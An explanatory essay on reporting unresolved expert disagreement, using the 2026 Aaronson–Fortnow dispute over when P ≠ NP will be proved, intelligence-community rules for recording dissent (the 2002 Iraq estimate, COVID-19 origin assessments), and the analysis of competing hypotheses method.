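# Can AI systems present unresolved expert disagreement without forcing a verdict?

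## What a faithful account of expert disagreement contains

An unresolved expert disagreement is a question that informed specialists answer differently and that the available evidence does not settle. Such questions arise in every field, from the effects of a diet to when someone will prove a famous conjecture, and people now put many of them to AI systems. A system can give a verdict, which states or implies that one answer is right, or it can report the disagreement by saying who holds which answer, how firmly and why. Reporting is difficult because a writer can imply a verdict without stating one, and a writer who tries too hard to avoid this may present a fringe view as if half the field held it, an error that critics of journalism call false balance.

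Most AI systems that answer such questions are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on a very large body of text. The network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and training adjusts the numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The developers then train the model further to answer users, using sample answers, people's ratings of competing answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. To answer a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and software picks one partly by chance, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers. Many models can also search the web, but without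 a search, the answer is based on text that the developers gathered before a cutoff date.

### What Aaronson and Fortnow disagree about

A dispute from the last weeks of 2026 over P versus NP, the best-known open problem in theoretical computer science, has most of the features that matter. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that for an input of size n, the running time grows no faster than n^k for some fixed k. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, who has written a popular book on the subject, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying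 every group. Whether P and NP are the same class was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

That autumn AI systems proved many famous conjectures. On 23 November the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that many in the field had seen as a step toward it. Two days later the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. But in a post on 3 December, Fortnow wrote, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

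Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about when a proof will come. Fortnow puts P ≠ NP first among his long-held beliefs about the problem, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gave it 96 per cent. "Experts disagree about P versus NP" would be a poor summary, because a reader would probably take it to mean that they disagree about whether P ≠ NP.

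The dispute over timing involves evidence, method, definitions and values. The question about evidence is whether a proof of VP ≠ VNP makes a proof of P ≠ NP more likely any time soon. Aaronson and Fortnow also differ in method. Aaronson reasons from the pace and depth of recent results, while Fortnow reviews the available proof techniques and finds none adequate. Definitions matter because "not far" specifies no date, so a proof in thirty years might count as near for a problem that dates from 1971 and still come too late for Fortnow. He also separates the formal question from the informal one, because P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. Values enter when Aaronson tells readers that they may despise the AI companies "for bulldozing our garden" or love them for the new vista, a choice that no theorem will settle. If an answer doesn't separate these, readers may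 expect more data to end a disagreement over values, or mistake a difference over a word for a difference over a fact.

### The parts of a faithful account

A faithful account first states each position in a form its holders would accept. "Fortnow doubts AI" fails this test. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. His narrower doubt is about proving P ≠ NP, which requires showing that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. He sees no good approach to doing so. "Aaronson expects a proof within months" also fails. The day before he wrote of the feeling in his bones, he said nobody knew whether the proof would come tomorrow, next month or in a year.

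Attribution needs a date as well as a name because an expert's forecasts and confidence can change. In a poll published in 2019, Fortnow joked that he would always put the resolution of P versus NP fifty years in the future. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97 to 95 per cent after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow certain searches must be, then rose to 96 per cent after the VP ≠ VNP result.

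A faithful account also conveys the weight of each position, meaning how much support it has, by number of experts or by strength of evidence. Two bloggers who disagree do not show that a field is evenly split. Gasarch has polled theorists three times on whether P equals NP. The share answering that P ≠ NP rose from 61 per cent in 2002 to 83 in 2012 and 88 in 2019, according to his report in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. Gasarch (2019) adds in *And the winner is Harambe!* that the share was 99 per cent among respondents who, in his judgment, had thought about the problem a lot. So the weight depends on who counts as an expert, though even the stricter count leaves a few serious dissenters, and Gasarch's report names Donald Knuth among them.

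Survey results also depend on the form of the question. In Gasarch's 2002 poll, 22 per cent of respondents said they did not know whether P equals NP, but nobody said so in his 2019 poll. He had moved from free-form email to an online survey with boxes to tick, and he suspects that people felt obliged to tick one. The undecided may have dropped out of the count for that reason.

In the poll Gasarch conducted in 2018 and published in 2019, about two thirds of respondents expected a resolution before 2100, and 22 per cent expected it in the 2020s. Those answers are eight years older than the results that moved Aaronson, so they cannot show how theorists divide now, and an honest account gives no current figure. A writer cannot supply one by counting people toward a position when they share only one of its premises. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, citing *New Scientist*, that Varun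 Kanade of Oxford thinks P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods. Fortnow thinks so too, but it does not follow that Kanade expects to wait a lifetime for them.

A faithful account also names the cruxes, the facts or assumptions that would move one side towards the other if they were settled. This dispute appears to have two. One is how much algebraic results reveal about ordinary computation. Before November, Aaronson had not expected a proof that matrix multiplication has an exponent above 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP, so when OpenAI produced the first proof, the second looked closer. In a 24 November post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow replied to such reasoning by pointing out that algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply, may be much weaker than circuits built from logic gates. A fast randomised test shows whether an algebraic circuit computes anything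 other than zero, but the matching question for logic circuits, whether any input makes the output true, is as hard as anything in NP even when the circuit is only two layers deep. If someone carried the November techniques over to logic circuits, Fortnow would lose one of his main reasons for disagreeing.

The other crux is whether AI can invent the missing techniques. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) wrote that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but still believed that P versus NP requires new techniques that AI will not find on its own. A commenter on his December post objected that if AI will soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, Fortnow must also be confident that human mathematicians would have failed for centuries, even though they have solved problems that looked just as hopeless. This crux seems to account for more of the disagreement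 than the first, and there is less evidence on it.

A faithful account should report an expert's confidence in the form the expert gave it. Aaronson gave a number for his confidence that P ≠ NP, but only a feeling about when a proof might come. Rewriting that feeling as "Aaronson thinks a proof is likely by 2028" would attribute to him a forecast he never made. Researchers have built numerical measures for some parts of a faithful account, mainly for how many of the experts' positions an answer includes.

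The last requirement is that the writer take no undeclared stance, which good intentions alone don't ensure. Suppose an answer said that Aaronson, at the end of an overwhelming week, feels in his bones that a proof is near, while Fortnow, who wrote a book on the problem, explains that no good approach exists. Nothing in it would be false, but most readers would come away believing Fortnow, partly because he "explains" while Aaronson "feels", and partly because only Fortnow gets a credential and the last word. If the answer instead gave Aaronson three paragraphs on the new lower bounds and Fortnow one line, it would favor Aaronson. Ending an otherwise even text by saying that caution seems wise for now would also give a verdict. Quoting the title of Aaronson's post without context would make him sound less considered than he was the day before, when he went through circuit sizes and the known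 barriers to proof.

### The novice and the two experts

A reader who has a faithful account may still need to decide whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman (2001) examined this problem for a novice choosing between two experts. Much of what the experts rely on is "esoteric", Goldman's term for what the novice lacks the knowledge to check. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice can still use.

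- The arguments that the experts give for their own view and against the rival one. A novice who cannot follow the premises may still notice that one expert keeps answering objections and the other does not.
- Agreement from other people who claim expertise.
- Appraisals of the two experts by third parties who can judge them, which includes degrees and other credentials.
- Signs of interest or bias, such as a funder with a stake in the answer.
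- Track records. Goldman thought that these might be the novice's best evidence, because an esoteric claim can become one that anybody can check. Only an astronomer can calculate an eclipse, but on the day everyone can see whether it happens.

For P versus NP, credentials favor neither man, and the arguments are largely esoteric. Track records help a little. Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years. His colleague Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, describes proofs that he had predicted he would not live to see. These errors count somewhat against forecasts of this type. On the other side, Fortnow noted that OpenAI's system had solved under a tenth of the problems it received for the October release, and that none of the solutions brought P versus NP any closer to being resolved.

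Goldman's best-known warning concerns the second item on his list. Ten experts who agree are stronger evidence than one only if they are to some degree independent. Suppose that X believes a hypothesis H, and that Y is a follower who believes whatever X believes. Then

If Y always believes H when X does, whether or not H is true, then Y's agreement adds no evidence for H beyond X's belief: P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) = P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false) = 1.

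If a second expert would agree with the first whether or not a claim were true, the second expert's agreement adds no evidence, and neither would that of a thousand more followers. The second expert's agreement does add evidence if it would have been somewhat less likely had the claim been false, even if the two didn't work independently. An account that reports what "most experts" think should therefore include, where it is known, whether those experts examined the matter themselves. This is especially important for language models, because their training text repeats popular claims many times, and the number of repetitions doesn't show how many people judged the claim independently.

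Philosophers also ask what experts should do when an equally informed and capable peer disagrees with them. David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill. One gets 43 dollars a share and the other 45, and both have been equally reliable in the past. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident, and Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a similar view. Neither friend has a reason, apart from the disputed sum, to think the other made the mistake. Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, replies that this gives the original evidence too little weight. If one friend added correctly, the figures on the bill support that friend's answer, and the disagreement is one more piece of evidence to weigh against them. The two sides differ over whether people may rely on the disputed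 reasoning when they judge who has erred. Someone reporting a disagreement need not resolve this, but should not apply the conciliatory answer on the experts' behalf without saying so, because averaging Aaronson and Fortnow into "a proof in a few decades", for example, produces a position that neither of them holds.

### When a verdict is in order

A writer should withhold a verdict only while the question is open. Once the evidence settles the question, the writer should give the answer, because continuing to list the old camps as live options would be false balance. The writer should also give a verdict when a reader asks for one, such as someone who has read both theorists and wants to know which forecast looks better. That verdict should be labeled as a judgment and kept separate from the report of who believes what.

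Questions can pass from open to settled quickly, as the exponent of matrix multiplication did. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81, and theorists then asked how low the exponent could go, calling the limit ω. It cannot be less than 2, because the product has n² entries to write down. By 2024 the best methods had reached about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). In early October 2026 OpenAI released a method with exponent 9/4, and on 24 November it proved that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4.

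A faithful account from September 2026 would have put ω somewhere between 2 and 2.371 and reported that many experts expected 2. The upper figure was wrong by mid-October, and the expectation was wrong by the end of November. A language model whose training text stops in September, answering without a search, would still present the question as open and give the most weight to an answer now known to be false. That answer was poorly supported even before it was disproved. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω = 2, although he saw no strong argument for it or for the alternative. If many of those colleagues had taken their confidence from one another, this is the situation Goldman warned about.

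The result also surprised specialists who followed the problem closely. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch wrote that after October he had expected either a further improvement or a long period without one, which would slowly persuade him that 9/4 was optimal. He had not considered that someone might prove it. OpenAI's lower bound settles the question for arithmetic operations, but nobody has proved the same bound for circuits made of logic gates. Gasarch reports that the "good money" is on the bound holding there too and on a long wait for the proof, though his own advice is to give it 35 days.

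## How intelligence agencies report dissent

Intelligence agencies have had to report unresolved questions for decades, and in the United States both Congress and the agencies have written rules for doing so. The eighteen U.S. agencies, known together as the intelligence community, often interpret the same evidence differently. Their readers, such as a president deciding whether to go to war, usually want one answer. In joint reports, the agencies therefore try to reach a common judgment but also record who disagrees with it.

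### From draft to estimate

The most formal joint report is the National Intelligence Estimate. *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (2007) describes how the National Intelligence Council, a small body of senior analysts, produces one. A council officer first circulates terms of reference, which set the questions and the schedule. One or more analysts write a draft, the council critiques it, and agency representatives review it line by line and decide how much confidence to attach to each key judgment. The agency heads then review the estimate before it goes to the president. Most estimates stay secret, though the government sometimes publishes the key judgments or an unclassified version.

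An agency that still disagrees when an intelligence estimate is finished can have its own view printed in it. During the Cold War, the dissent usually appeared in a footnote, and analysts still speak of "taking a footnote". Later estimates often put it in parentheses beside the disputed judgment or in a separate box.

Line-by-line negotiation can also hide a disagreement, because representatives may settle on a phrase that each understands differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office for most of the 1950s and 1960s, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 he and his colleagues agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

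### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

In September 2002, US senators about to vote on a war asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons. The intelligence agencies finished *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* in about three weeks. Its first paragraph stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. A note in parentheses referred readers to an alternative view at the end of the key judgments.

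That view came from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR). INR thought Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep the means of building them. But it did not see "a compelling case" that he was running a full program, and it declined to predict when Iraq could have a bomb.

The agencies disagreed mainly about a set of high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, thought the tubes were probably for something else. INR agreed and thought artillery rockets were the most likely use. Because of other evidence, the Department of Energy still agreed with the majority that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. A count of agencies therefore put the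 department in the majority, even though its experts rejected the evidence that the majority found most persuasive.

INR's dissent was clear, attributed and reasoned, but part of it was hard to find. INR called the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but this remark appeared in the material on aluminum tubes, about sixty pages from the passage on uranium. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence found that the remark had ended up there by accident.

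The public saw even less of the dissent. On 4 October 2002 the CIA released an unclassified paper that left out INR's alternative view. The CIA wrote that most specialists thought the tubes were for enrichment and some thought they were for conventional weapons, but it didn't name either group. It had also removed phrases such as "we judge", which turned several judgments into statements of fact. The Senate committee concluded that leaving out the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' views to the public.

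Many people who had access to the full estimate didn't read it. In *Warning in Iraq Report Unread*, Dana Milbank and Dana Priest (2003) reported that White House officials admitted neither President Bush nor his national security adviser had read all of it. Priest later reported, citing congressional aides, that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary.

After the invasion, the team that searched for the weapons reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, and found no concerted effort to restart it. INR had been closer to the truth than the majority on the nuclear question, but it had agreed with them that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which the team did not find either. No agency dissented on that point, so a rule about where to print dissents would not have helped. It is also hard to say whether a better-placed nuclear dissent would have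 changed many votes, since the undisputed part of the estimate already gave senators a reason for war.

### What the law and the directive require

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, after the inquiries into Iraq and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. Section 1017 requires the director to set up a process, with someone in charge of it, for agencies to conduct "alternative analysis" as appropriate. The act equates this with red-team analysis, in which a separate group challenges a report's conclusions. Red-team analysis belongs to a family of techniques that agencies had seldom tested when the research organization RAND reviewed them in 2016. Section 1019 also requires reviews of finished reports to check, among other things, whether the reports express uncertainty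 properly and include alternative analyses where appropriate.

The act is stricter about National Intelligence Estimates than about ordinary reports, whose writers may omit a rival case if they think none is appropriate. It requires the National Intelligence Council to include the alternative views that agencies hold, and each estimate to present and explain any alternative conclusions.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the detailed rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The 2015 standards still apply, and later amendments concern annual training and the official who hears analysts' complaints. Analysts must identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is large. They should state the assumptions their argument depends on, explain what follows if these are wrong, and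 name developments that would change the judgment. When two agencies differ significantly, the report's users should be told.

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good a basis the analysts have for judging it, including the quantity and quality of their sources. Suppose a doctor gives two patients each a 60 per cent chance of recovery. One has a disease with thousands of recorded cases, and the other has a disease with only five. The likelihood is the same, but the doctor should have much less confidence in the second figure, because one more case could change it a lot.

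For likelihood, analysts must use one of two fixed sets of terms and should not mix them:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

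Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to prevent readers from confusing them. No such rule applied to the 2002 estimate. Its drafters wrote, under the heading of moderate confidence, that Iraq was "likely" to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009, and a hurried reader could mistake one measure for the other.

Other parts of the directive push analysts toward a verdict. Analysts should put a clear main message up front, and they should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. They can meet these standards if their main message is that their agencies disagree, but they may have trouble persuading an impatient reader to accept that as a main message.

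### COVID-19: a report without a joint verdict

The agencies applied these rules to the origin of COVID-19, a question they could not settle. In 2021 President Biden asked them to review the evidence. ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) said that every agency found two hypotheses plausible, that a person caught the virus naturally from an infected animal or that the first infection came from a laboratory-associated incident, probably involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2023 Congress required ODNI to declassify more information, and ODNI (2023) reported a slightly different split among the agencies than in 2021. The CIA changed its position in January 2025.

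| Body | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural, low confidence | Natural | Natural |
| FBI | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| Department of Energy | Undecided | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | No change reported |

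The 2021 text named only the council, and the other names come from later disclosures. The 2023 report contained no confidence levels for these positions. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the Department of Energy had been undecided but now favored a laboratory leak, with low confidence.

The CIA's changed assessment of COVID's origin shows why likelihood and confidence need to be separated. *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reports that the agency thought a laboratory origin more likely than a natural one but had low confidence in this judgment and still considered both plausible. The CIA had no new intelligence and reached its view by reanalyzing existing material. "Low confidence" means that the evidence was too thin or contradictory for the agency to rely much on its own ranking, not that it thought a laboratory leak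 improbable.

A National Intelligence Council memo of 17 January 2025 recorded the new split. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, two agencies had also changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting, but their names are redacted. The group, which investigates public health issues, obtained the memo through a lawsuit. In its cover letter, ODNI (2026) listed seven agencies and departments that had withheld parts of the two released documents. No later joint assessment had become public by December 2026. In June, the Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* still described the agencies as divided. Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, reported that a retired officer disputed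 ODNI's claim that it could release no more, arguing that the intelligence reports stayed readable after redaction.

The 2021 and 2023 texts differ greatly in how well they describe the disagreement. In 2021 ODNI wrote out the case for each hypothesis. Analysts who favored a natural origin pointed out that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had come from animals, and that far more hunters, farmers and merchants than laboratory workers have contact with animals. Those who favored a laboratory incident stressed that Wuhan researchers had worked with inadequate precautions. They also noted that the closest known bat viruses came from Yunnan, far from Wuhan, and that researchers bringing samples to the city could link the two places.

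ODNI also wrote in its 2021 assessment that the matter might be settled by identifying the specific path by which an animal infected a person, or by proving that a Wuhan laboratory had handled the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak. Several researchers at the institute had reportedly had symptoms consistent with COVID-19 in autumn 2019, but ODNI judged in the same assessment that this well-known evidence did not point to either origin. It explained in its 2023 report that a number of diseases could have caused the symptoms. Analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which analysts score each item of evidence against every hypothesis, is meant to expose evidence that does not help them choose between hypotheses.

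ODNI's 2023 report expressly does not address the merits of the two hypotheses about COVID-19's origin. It attributes the split to differences in how agencies weigh intelligence, scientific publications and gaps in both, but gives no example. It says the FBI and the Department of Energy favored a laboratory incident "for different reasons", but doesn't give either agency's reasons. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the two agencies found separate evidence or rejected each other's arguments. U.S. Right to Know's *Report shows U.S. intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology is thin* similarly criticized ODNI for giving neither evidence nor a confidence level for its statement that almost all agencies thought the virus was not genetically engineered.

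A list of agencies also hides disagreement inside each one. The 2021 text reports that analysts at the three undecided agencies were split, with some favoring a natural origin, some a laboratory origin, and some considering the two equally likely. The 2023 text omits this. Readers then tend to treat the list as a score. In GZERO Media's *Lessons from the COVID lab-leak fiasco*, a commentator put it at 5–2 for natural origin. That score gives the council the same weight as an agency, leaves out the undecided agencies, and assumes that each position is a separate judgment. James Erdman, a CIA operations officer who had reviewed the records for ODNI, testified to a Senate committee in May 2026 that the council's position came from a five-to-one vote in a single office, and that the reviewers found no other explanation for it. Paul and Johnson (2026), the senators who chaired the committee and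 its investigations panel, published the testimony.

Neither text gives the probability of each origin. With two main hypotheses, "most likely" could mean 51 per cent or 90 per cent, and the term is not on the directive's scale. The 2021 assessment also appears to break the rule against putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. ODNI wrote that most agencies assessed "with low confidence" that the virus "probably" was not genetically engineered.

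### Assess the uncertainty or give a bottom line?

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012) that analysts should try to assess uncertainty rather than eliminate it. They drew on nearly 400 declassified National Intelligence Estimates and on leading guides to analytic method. Much of the practice they found aimed to identify the possibility most likely to be true. They objected that the available evidence often makes this impossible, and that trying can make an estimate less accurate and less useful.

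The objection about usefulness arises because decisions can depend on how likely each hypothesis is. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if the less likely of two hypotheses is true. On average, the precaution is worth buying if that hypothesis has a probability above 10 per cent, because 0.1 × $100 million = $10 million. An official who learns only which hypothesis is more likely cannot tell whether the other has a probability of 5 per cent or 45 per cent, and so cannot decide whether to buy the precaution.

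The usual objection to leaving a disagreement unresolved is that policymakers need a bottom line. They have little time and less expertise than the analysts, and if the analysts decline to choose, the officials will choose for themselves, perhaps by picking the agency they like. Erdman argued this bluntly in the testimony Paul and Johnson published. He said that managers should not count the analysts on each side and talk about split decisions, and that the council had failed in its duty to produce a consolidated answer. By his account, the CIA changed its position in late 2024 because its leaders told analysts that they had to choose between an animal origin and a laboratory origin. If so, the CIA gave its "low confidence" verdict in January 2025 because its leaders had required one.

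In 2011, officials' estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ranged from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. In a 2015 article on the search for bin Laden, Friedman and Zeckhauser show that analysts can always reduce such a range to a single probability. They recommend that analysts use confidence to indicate how far that probability might move with new information. Officials then get a single estimate, and analysts don't have to pretend that the matter is settled.

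If Obama had been given only a single probability that bin Laden was in Abbottabad, he would not have known that some officials were almost certain and others doubtful, or why. He might have learned more by questioning both groups than from the average of their estimates. Both the average and the spread of estimates seem useful for making a decision, but a reader who wants to know what experts think mainly needs the spread.

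### Pressure on the analysts

Rules can bring a dissent to readers only if analysts are willing to write it. In 2025 and 2026, critics of the agencies and critics of the Trump administration both alleged that officials had punished people for unwelcome analysis, though they named different victims.

Erdman alleged that CIA managers had suppressed the case for a laboratory leak. He testified that eight of the ten analysts on a CIA review team favored a laboratory origin in late 2022, and that six of the team's seven technical experts still did the following March. He said managers without relevant expertise then changed the conclusion to say that the agency might never precisely know the origin. Two analysts complained to the ombudsman, and Erdman said the CIA later moved its dissenters to other work and promoted the managers. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar allegation from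 ODNI, that agency leaders had threatened the promotion of analysts who favored a leak.

Erdman testified under oath, but much of his testimony relies on what unnamed whistleblowers told his group. He also said that the CIA refused to hand over records that might have explained its decisions. DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, reviewed the documents that ODNI released in June 2026 and found none showing retaliation against supporters of the leak theory. This weakens ODNI's claim to have documented such retaliation, but it does not refute Erdman, because the CIA withheld the records he most wanted.

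In other cases, analysts contradicted the president. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council assessed that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, although President Trump had asserted the opposite to justify deportations. The FBI partly dissented, taking a position closer to the president's. The New York Times reported that an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had asked for changes so that nobody could use the document against her or the president. In May she dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence. In August the defense secretary dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose analysts had written a preliminary, low-confidence assessment that American strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only months. The Pentagon gave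 no detailed reason, so the link between the assessment and his dismissal is an inference.

*What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that analysts are learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances that they can protect their jobs only by staying silent. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has also ordered 19 assessments from the past decade retracted or substantially revised on the grounds that they were politically biased, according to Fox News' *Biden-era CIA assessment points to COVID-19 lab-leak theory*. Some of those assessments may have deserved it. But an analyst who knows that a future director may withdraw a report has another reason to avoid contested conclusions. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this effect, because there is no record of the dissents that analysts decide not to write.

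The government's political leaders eventually published their own verdict on the origin of COVID-19. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the pandemic's true origin. In June 2026, as Gabbard was leaving office, she released documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* and accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute, of manipulating the agencies' assessments. DiResta found that the documents contained no assessment that research Fauci funded had caused the pandemic, and that officials had rejected him as an outside reviewer because he would appear to have a conflict of interest. Gabbard's title gave no indication that the National Intelligence Council and four agencies still favored a natural origin in the latest publicly known joint assessment.

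## Analysis of competing hypotheses: method and tests

Analysts use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) while they are still working out what they think, whereas rules about printing dissent apply once agencies have formed their views. ACH is a structured analytic technique, a written procedure that analysts follow step by step to expose assumptions and alternatives. The National Academies describe it as perhaps the best known of these techniques. The standard account is *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). The CIA published the book, which grew out of articles Richards Heuer wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986.

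Analysts often pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does. But much of that evidence may fit the rival answers equally well. Heuer wanted to break this habit, and ACH is supposed to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favor evidence for what one already believes.

### The eight steps

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives this procedure:

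1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of analysts who have different perspectives.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Include assumptions, and note anything that should be visible if a hypothesis were true but is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
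4. Refine the matrix. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and remove evidence that does not help to choose between them.
5. Draw tentative conclusions about how likely each hypothesis is, by trying to disprove hypotheses rather than prove them.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, not just the most likely one.
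8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

In the first step, analysts should drop a hypothesis only if there is evidence against it, not merely because nobody has found evidence for it. Heuer's example is India's nuclear tests of 1998. American agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon. But a government that wanted to avoid foreign pressure would have hidden its preparations, so the lack of signs was weak evidence that India had no plans to test.

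Heuer thought the third step was perhaps the most important, because it shows which evidence is diagnostic, meaning more probable under one hypothesis than under another. A high temperature is a sign that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Heuer illustrated the matrix with invented evidence on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein had no diagnostic value, since he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents had some, because they were more likely if Iraq was planning an attack. The reported illnesses among Wuhan researchers would count for little in a COVID-19 matrix because they, too, have little diagnostic value.

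In the fifth step, the analyst treats the hypothesis with the fewest minuses as probably the most likely. Heuer called this a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than the rest, and he told analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He advised analysts who disagree with the result to add whatever factors the matrix left out. This is sensible if the matrix is incomplete, but it also lets analysts keep adding factors until their preferred hypothesis wins.

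Several of these steps would help someone write a faithful account of a disagreement. In the sixth, analysts look for something close to cruxes, and in the seventh, they keep the less likely hypotheses in the report. Heuer also suggested that colleagues who disagree could use the matrix to find exactly where they differ. But ACH ends in a ranking with one hypothesis at the top. A finished matrix also has only one mark in each cell, so a team that disagrees about a cell has to negotiate a mark or draw several matrices. The matrix lists the hypotheses the analysts considered but doesn't record who believes each one.

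### Scoring and Bayes' rule

Heuer let analysts choose their own notation. Later versions use numbers, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami explain in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018). Analysts rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to 2 (highly consistent), and then add up only the negative ratings. The paper gives an example with two hypotheses and five items of evidence:

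| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| ACH score (negative ratings only) | −2 | −1 |

ACH ranks B as more likely, although four items strongly fit A and almost nothing fits B. If every rating counted, A would score 6 and B would score 0. The first four items fit A better than B, so they are diagnostic by Heuer's definition, but they don't affect the ranking.

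Heuer ignored supporting evidence because it is easy to find many facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas a single inconsistent fact may be enough to reject one. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that science advances by refuting hypotheses. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but intelligence hypotheses usually concern particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single report can seldom refute them.

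Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, counts both support and contradiction. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses).

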